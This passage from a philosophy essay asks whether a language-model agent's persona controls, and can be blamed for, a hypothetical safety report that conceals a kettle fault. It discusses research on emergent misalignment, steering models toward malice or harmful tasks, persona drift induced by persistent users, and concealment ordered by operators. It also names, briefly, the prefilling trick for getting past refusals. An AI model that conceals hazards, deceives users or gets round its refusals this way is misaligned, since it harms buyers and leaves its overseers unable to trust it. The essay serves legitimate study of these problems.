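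The condition therefore fails for some choices and holds to some degree for others. The degree depends on how strongly the agent's judgment affects its act across likely wordings, and on whether the remaining variation is small enough for the stakes. Sensitivity to wording is tolerable when the reasons are closely balanced, as they may be in a quarrel about caffeinated tea. It is much less tolerable when a kettle can burn people, and an agent that responds well in the first case may still lack adequate control in the second. If an engineer found that the kettle agent's judgment made a 70-point difference under every ordinary wording, they could reasonably say that it had considerable control over its safety reports, but they would have to test it again before saying the same about how it handles refunds.

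## Whether the argument carries over from weights to persona

The engineer's tests measure how far the kettle agent acts on its judgments, but they do not establish what the agent is. The judgment in the working notes could belong to the weights, to this one run of the task or to the assistant character whose voice the notes use. Pettit did not face this problem with companies, because people already agree on roughly where a company begins and ends.

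### Weights, conversation or persona

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare the candidates for what a language model's beliefs and aims would belong to, if it has any. They mention responsibility as one reason the answer matters, since people blame individuals only for their own actions.

The weights are a poor candidate for the agent because no single set of beliefs and aims fits everything they produce. They stay the same throughout a conversation, and the same weights produce a careful safety report for one user and a villain's monologue for another. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a service may process one turn of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine handles many people's conversations at once.

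A more natural candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever hardware it runs on. Philosophers call this a virtual instance. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the "thread", a conversation with its memory, which can continue even if the service switches models partway through. He describes what users talk to as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which avoids claiming that it has a genuine mind.

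Beckmann and Butlin object that switching models breaks a connection that the text alone can't preserve. As a network processes each token, it stores intermediate results that it uses to process later tokens. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the new line began and guided the words leading up to the rhyme. A different model taking over mid-line would receive the words but not the plan. Similarly, as the kettle agent reads the test records, it might form a plan to warn buyers, and that plan could shape the report even if it never appears in the notes.

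Beckmann and Butlin then add two candidates of their own, both based on personas. The agent might be the part of a conversation during which one persona is active, in which case each of the manufacturer's 100 safety reports had a different author. Or it might be the whole set of mechanisms that produce a persona wherever it appears, in which case one assistant wrote all 100 reports, though it remembered none of the others while writing each one. They regard both as serious rivals to the virtual instance and don't choose between them.

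The virtual instance, the thread and the stretch of persona all cover the same activity if the assistant persona lasts from the opening of the test records to the filing of the report. The engineer's measurements then apply equally to each. If the persona changes partway through, the three candidates no longer all cover the same activity.

### The case for the persona

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the fullest case for treating the persona as the agent. The three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and don't claim the idea is new. In the first stage of training, a network learns to continue text by and about people. Suppose a story says that Linda wants a reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. To continue it well, the network has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. By the end of this stage, it can simulate a huge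 variety of characters. Later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines its traits. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do to Linda and David.

The best evidence from Marks and colleagues is that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior more broadly. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it a little further on a small set of examples) to slip security holes into code that users had requested. It then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who sabotages code is more likely than an honest programmer to be malicious in other ways, so training on sabotage makes the Assistant more like such a person. If the users in the training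 examples explicitly ask for insecure code, the wider malice doesn't appear, although the code is the same. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

Someone who thought language models only repeat patterns of text would have had little reason to expect that difference. But researchers already knew most of these results when Marks and colleagues set out the model, so those results support it less than a successful prediction of something new would.

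Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. They also describe a middle position, in which training produces a simple "router" that picks whichever persona will serve some goal, such as keeping users engaged, even if no persona has that goal.

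Some of their observations count against a strong shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. A hidden agent with steady aims would presumably have shown some sign of them outside conversations too. In another test, the prompt had a user toss a coin to decide whether the model would solve a probability puzzle or calculate how to poison a city's water supply, and the text broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's sentence with the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the network from which Anthropic had trained it usually gave each result about half the time. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected what the network wrote for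 the user. Perhaps the Assistant's traits influence everything the network writes, or perhaps the network has acquired the preferences itself.

### Role-play and prediction

Murray Shanahan and colleagues are more cautious about personas. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), they deny that the underlying network has an authentic voice or schemes behind its characters, and conclude that "it is role-play all the way down". *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds a doubt based on sampling. Because each token comes from a random draw, a model is playing a set of characters that all fit the conversation so far, rather than one definite character. After the kettle agent's notes, the text might continue in the voice of a conscientious inspector or of a loyal employee who knows when to keep quiet. On this view, a draw that leads to an omission only narrows down which character is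 speaking, without interfering with anyone's judgment.

The doubt is serious for a network that has only learned to predict text, and less serious after further training has concentrated the probability on one sort of character. Many of the remaining characters also differ in ways that don't matter here. For example, a cheerful inspector and a gloomy one would both warn the buyers. The differences would matter if some characters warned the buyers and others concealed the problem, because the engineer would then see the same split between disclosure and omission whether one character sometimes slipped or two characters took turns. The engineer couldn't tell which was happening by counting reports, but might be able to by examining the inside of the network.

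A sceptic can also say that nobody decides anything, because the network only predicts what an assistant would write. The network does work by prediction, but predicting what a character would write requires some representation of what the character is like. If that representation includes an evaluation of the options, and the evaluation determines what the software submits, then describing the process as prediction doesn't rule out judgment.

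Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between acting and merely role-playing looks "a little moot" once a model can send emails. The distinction doesn't matter to someone the model harms, but it does matter for blame. If an actor playing Hamlet really stabs a colleague, people blame the actor, who had their own reasons and could have stopped, and not Hamlet. If the operating-system view is right, a language model has nobody in the actor's position, so the persona is the only candidate for blame inside the system. That doesn't show that the persona can be blamed, as List's hurricane example illustrates. Anyone who thinks it can be needs evidence that its states make a difference to what happens.

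### Changing a persona from the inside

To process each token, a network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can change these while the model is running, which lets them alter a trait without altering a word of the prompt. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a widely used way of finding the right change in their 2025 work on persona vectors. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain description of a trait and compares two sets of activations:

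v = mean(h when the model shows the trait) − mean(h when it does not)

During a later run, the researcher replaces h, the list of activations at some layer, with h + αv, where v is the persona vector. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, sycophancy, a tendency to make things up and four milder traits in two small open models. They also used the vectors to predict and control the personality changes that narrow training produced.

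This procedure, known as steering, is close to a direct test of List and Menzies's two counterfactuals. To test the negative one, the engineer would keep the prompt and notes the same, weaken the kettle agent's candour and see whether the warnings disappear. To test the positive one, they would leave its candour in place, vary other things and see whether the warnings continue. As a check, they could also push the activations equally far in a random direction. If that also removed the warnings, the engineer would have learned only that the network is easy to disrupt. Suppose the results were as follows.

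| Change to the activations | Disclosure when the notes call the fault serious | Disclosure when they call it trivial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% |
| Candour weakened | 12% | 5% |
| Random push of the same size | 94% | 6% |

In this invented example, judging the fault dangerous rather than trivial in the notes raises the disclosure rate by 90 percentage points if the agent is candid, but by only 7 if it is not. Candour makes the agent much more likely to warn of a fault it thinks dangerous, but makes no difference if it thinks the fault trivial.

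Nobody has published this experiment on safety reports, but similar ones exist for other traits. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the internal changes behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler components, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million components, they took 1,000 whose activity had risen after training on bad advice, steered the model with each and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. They named the most effective one the "toxic persona" because the texts that activated it most were usually quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in models that narrow training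 had made misaligned. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.

The corrupted models were also easy to repair. Training on about 120 examples of secure code cut the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% in a model that had learned from insecure code, and a similar amount of good health advice cut it to 0.5%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found components in four open models that could cause or reverse misalignment. Steering with a single component made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases and brought misaligned ones back almost to normal.

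These results concern character in general, whereas the control condition concerns choices based on value judgments. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying such choices in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between two tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to score how much each model favoured each task. They then looked for a direction in the activations that predicted the scores. For Gemma, the predictions for new tasks correlated at 0.87 with scores from a separate set of choices.

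To test whether this direction affects choice, they took 150 new pairs of tasks, added the vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma chose the steered task about 1% or about 99% of the time, depending on the vector's sign. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The steering even made Gemma prefer harmful tasks to harmless ones.

Scores along the direction also depended on the persona. With the ordinary assistant persona, harmless tasks scored 4.52 points higher than harmful ones on average. When the prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher. A separate model that only encoded the text of the conversations didn't show this reversal, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain it. The vector that Gilg and colleagues found with the assistant also controlled the choices of six other personas, moving the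 average from about 5% to about 95%. The personas seem to share part of the mechanism for evaluating options but differ in which options they rate highly.

Steering is a limited test of control. Making a person's arm rise with an electrode doesn't show that their intentions normally raise it, and a large enough push could put a network into a state it would never reach on its own. Weakening a trait the model already has is therefore better evidence about ordinary behaviour than adding one it lacks. The same method also failed to steer Qwen, the larger of Gilg and colleagues' two models, which may represent preferences differently. Some internal judgments don't steer behaviour either, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues found with judgments that an action should be blocked.

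### Candour as a program

Given these findings, Pettit's argument can be applied to the kettle agent. The persona's judgment that the fault is serious corresponds to the committee's decision, and the persona's candour corresponds to the constitution, because candour connects such judgments to what the agent writes.

| At the company | In the agent |
|---|---|
| The constitution | The persona's standing traits, such as candour |
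| The committee's decision | The judgment that the fault is serious |
| What individual members do | Particular activations and sequences of tokens |
| The report that somebody files | The report that the software files |

Jackson and Pettit's first condition is that the higher-level fact can be realised in many ways. Candour easily meets this condition. If the vector v captures it, its strength is the single number v · h / |v|, and fixing that number leaves the thousands of other dimensions of h free to vary. The agent can also express the same judgment in many different notes. Christina Lu and colleagues observed this kind of variation when they tracked a model's persona through a conversation for *The Assistant Axis* (2026). Beckmann and Butlin point out that the persona occupied a range of activations and fluctuated within it, as a person's mood does without making them someone else.

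The second condition, that almost every realisation includes something sufficient for the effect, is harder to meet. At temperature 1 no pattern of activations is sufficient for a warning, because activations only set the odds of one, so the implementing cause must also include the random draws. If the disclosure rate is 0.953, 95.3% of the combinations of activations and draws lead to a warning. Published results vary widely by this measure. Gemma's preference vector more or less ensured the choice of task at the strongest settings. A component that produces misbehaviour in at most 62% of cases makes misbehaviour likely but does not ensure it.

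The third condition is that the actual realisation includes such a cause. For example, the manufacturer's software might insert a standard warning whenever the test records contain a temperature above some limit. The persona may be candid enough that it would have warned buyers anyway, but if the software inserted the warning first, candour doesn't explain why the warning is there. The engineer can check this by removing the insertion rule and, separately, by weakening the agent's candour while leaving the rule in place.

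An agent can therefore meet all three conditions for a given choice, though it meets the second only to a degree. Programming also requires, as List and Menzies added, that the report would have been different without the judgment. In the invented results above, it usually would have been different.

### Bees, employees and activations

The argument against group control depended on the members being agents themselves. Pettit illustrates this by contrasting a company with a swarm of bees. When a swarm settles on a new nest site, the bees do all the flying, but nobody holds a bee responsible for where the swarm goes. The product manager can weigh reasons and refuse to file a misleading report, which is why her control seems to leave no room for the company's.

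A language-model agent is like the swarm in this respect. Activations and tokens produce all of its behavior, but they don't weigh reasons, so they can't be in control instead of the persona. Premise G2, that the members control what they do, has no true counterpart for activations and tokens, so the argument against group control doesn't apply to the persona.

Szigeti's dilemma is that either a group's members lose their control or the group's role reduces to theirs. Both results are a problem for a company, but neither is for an AI agent, because activations can't be blamed for anything. If the persona's judgment is the cause and the exact activations are not, nobody escapes blame. If both are causes, the persona's role may reduce to that of its activations, but the blame doesn't pass to them, just as a person's blame doesn't pass to their neurons.

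A rival to the Assistant could still exist inside the network. If the shoggoth view were true, the network would have aims of its own and might let the Assistant warn buyers only as long as this served them. It could otherwise override the Assistant, and the conflict between two controllers would return. Gilg and colleagues looked for signs of an underlying agent by checking whether probes (simple predictors of preferences) trained on different personas converged on a common set of preferences. They found no clear evidence of convergence. This is only modest support for the view that no such rival exists, because they tested a small set of personas.

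The comparison with bees removes an objection, but it does not show that the persona is fit to be held responsible, since nobody holds a swarm responsible either. A persona would still have to meet Pettit's other conditions, including having the understanding needed to judge the options, and Keshet would deny that it could. The people who might compete with the persona for control are outside it, as List's contrast with companies implies.

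### No deputy

If the product manager refuses to write the report, her deputy can step in. The kettle agent has no equivalent substitute, because the model generates one token at a time and the texts it might have written instead exist only as probabilities. Boiling water is more like the company in this respect, since many other molecules are actually striking the glass.

The analogy still holds despite this difference, because Jackson and Pettit's conditions require only that a suitable cause be present in nearly all the ways things could have gone, not that a substitute be available. But the difference does change where the reliability comes from. A company can tolerate fairly unreliable managers if it has enough of them, whereas an agent without a checking step has to get the report right in one attempt.

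A long report offers several places to mention the overheating, so the agent might recover from an early omission. But these chances are not independent, because each token depends on the text before it. Marks and colleagues observe that models often go to great lengths to stay consistent with what they have already written. People exploit this by starting a model's answer for it with words such as "Sure, I'm happy to help", after which the natural continuation is to comply with a request the model would otherwise refuse. Similarly, a report that opens by calling the kettle safe is likely to go on in the same way, whereas a deputy who took over from the product manager could reconsider the matter.

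### When the persona gives way

A company's staff could also work for a different company, but that change doesn't usually happen within hours, whereas weights can produce another persona within a single conversation. Lu and colleagues prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and compared the resulting activations. They found that the roles differed mainly in how far each was from the ordinary assistant. They call this dimension the Assistant Axis and describe a model's position on it as "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting can push a model away from the assistant end, and some ordinary conversations make it drift.

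In one conversation, repeated questions about the model's own experience led it to describe itself as conscious. This behaviour disappeared when the researchers stopped its activations from drifting too far along the axis. Beckmann and Butlin then ran a small experiment on the same kind of conversation with Qwen 3 32B. They edited only the stored activations from the model's earlier turns, not the text, moving them about 15% along the axis. They asked "who are you?" ten times with and without the edit. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a language model every time with it. The persona therefore persists partly because the model keeps drawing on its own earlier states.

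Not every new role replaces the persona. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish superficial roles from personas, which affect behaviour in almost every context. An assistant that is only playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, but a model that has taken on the character more deeply does not. If the manufacturer tells the kettle agent to write as a marketing expert, the agent may adopt a sales-minded style but keep the same concern for buyers. The engineer can check this by testing whether the agent's judgment that the fault is serious still affects what it does as much as usual.

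Suppose a salesman talks to the agent for an hour, and by the end a persona that doesn't care about buyers has replaced the one that wrote the notes. The new persona reads the notes and leaves the fault out of its report. If the agent is the virtual instance, the same agent judged the fault serious and then, after a drastic change of character, concealed it. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but people usually regard him as the same person. If the agent is instead the stretch of conversation with one persona, the first agent never filed a report, and a second one concealed the fault.

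The comparison with Gage has some force, because the later persona can access the earlier one's stored states, as Gage could access his old memories. But we can assign blame for the omission without settling whether the comparison holds. Either way, tests of the candid persona don't show how well the later persona's judgments control what it does, because the control the engineer measured lasts only as long as the candid persona does.

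Marks and colleagues describe how a network could give users a false impression without any of its personas lying. In their example, a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers then train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both would mislead the user, but Bob wouldn't be lying. If the kettle agent's omissions arose from a similar switch to a persona with no grasp of product safety, the network would still be concealing information, but no persona would have chosen to conceal it. Pettit's argument would then fail for those runs, even if the network as a whole misled buyers every time.

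### A cause or a summary?

A persona might be only a description of how a model tends to behave, like the crime profile to which Szigeti compared a group's program. The comparison is apt if "the agent is candid" means only that it usually tells buyers the truth. Candour in that sense can't explain the agent's warnings, because they are part of the behaviour it describes.

Interventions show that at least some traits are more than descriptions, since changing the activations for a trait changes what the model does, while rewriting a profile does not. But researchers who find a pattern in a model that already misbehaves may have found only an effect of the misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by identifying the relevant part of a model's internal activity before any training in misbehaviour, then testing it against random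 controls of the same size. The paper calls this the difference between "a pre-existing cause and a post-hoc descriptor". Wang and colleagues likewise trained their sparse autoencoder on ordinary text before looking for the components behind misalignment.

It is less clear that a whole persona is a cause. Wang and colleagues found that different components produced different kinds of misbehaviour, and that no single component matched the pattern in any corrupted model. They also chose the label "the toxic persona" for one direction after seeing which texts activated it. A persona may be a useful name for many causes that tend to occur together. That is enough for the kettle agent to control its report, which requires only the relevant judgment and the trait that makes the judgment effective.

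Critics could accept every experiment and still reply that the causes belong to the network's representation of a character rather than to the character itself. Shakespeare's idea of Hamlet as hesitant affected what he wrote, but Hamlet affected nothing. Marks and colleagues leave themselves open to this reply by referring to the network's model of the Assistant.

The reply works for Hamlet because Shakespeare had his own judgments, separate from Hamlet's, and chose the words for his own reasons. If a network has no separate evaluation of whether buyers should get a warning, the evaluation that guides the report is the Assistant character's, and there is no author's judgment to contrast it with. Gilg and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because the values they measured changed with the persona. But if later work finds that networks evaluate options independently of any persona,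 the comparison with Shakespeare will become much stronger.

### Operators and users

A persona depends on other people in a way an employee does not. The developer trains it, the operator writes its standing instructions, and the user's messages can strengthen or displace it. In Pettit's terms, the operator's prompt may program for a persona, while the persona's judgment programs for what goes into the report.

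Some invented figures show how the two kinds of control combine. Let q be the share of runs in which the candid assistant persona lasts until the report is filed. That persona discloses the fault with probability 0.953, and any persona that replaces it does so with probability 0.1. The overall disclosure rate is 0.953q + 0.1(1 − q).

| Share of runs in which the assistant lasts | Omissions per 100 reports | Slips by the assistant | Omissions by a replacement |
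|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 38.8 | 2.8 | 36.0 |

An operator whose instructions lower q from 99% to 60% causes about 33 more omissions per 100 reports, while the assistant's own slips become slightly rarer because it writes fewer reports. The assistant has as much control as before over the reports it does write, but an operator who knows what the instructions do controls how often the assistant writes one.

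If the operator deliberately prompts the model to become a persona that enjoys deceiving buyers, that persona may choose on the basis of its own value judgments, though bad ones. Pettit's control condition does not by itself rule it out as a candidate for blame. But the operator has done something worse than hiring a dishonest employee, because the employee already existed, while the operator brought this persona into the conversation to get the concealment. The operator is therefore responsible for the omission, even if the persona is too. Anyone who accepts Courtenage's argument about manipulation would go further and excuse the persona altogether.

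An operator can also leave the persona in place and give it an order. If the instructions tell the assistant to keep the overheating out of the report, the operator programs for the omission much as the committee did. The assistant's control then depends on whether its judgment can still lead it to refuse. The engineer could test this by comparing how often it obeys when the fault is dangerous and when it is trivial. If the rates are the same, the order has stopped its judgment from affecting the report, and the operator alone controls what buyers learn. If it usually refuses in dangerous cases, it shares control with the operator, and its occasional obedience is a failure for which both might be candidates for blame.

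Users usually have less power than operators, but a persistent user can replace a persona within a single conversation, as the salesman did. Someone who causes the same drift by accident, perhaps by talking about their feelings, contributes to the omission without controlling it. Lu and colleagues' limit on activations suggests that a provider could prevent some of these changes. If a provider knows about the drift, can stop it at reasonable cost and still sells the model for safety reports, it controls how often the persona fails, even though it never sees the kettle's test records.
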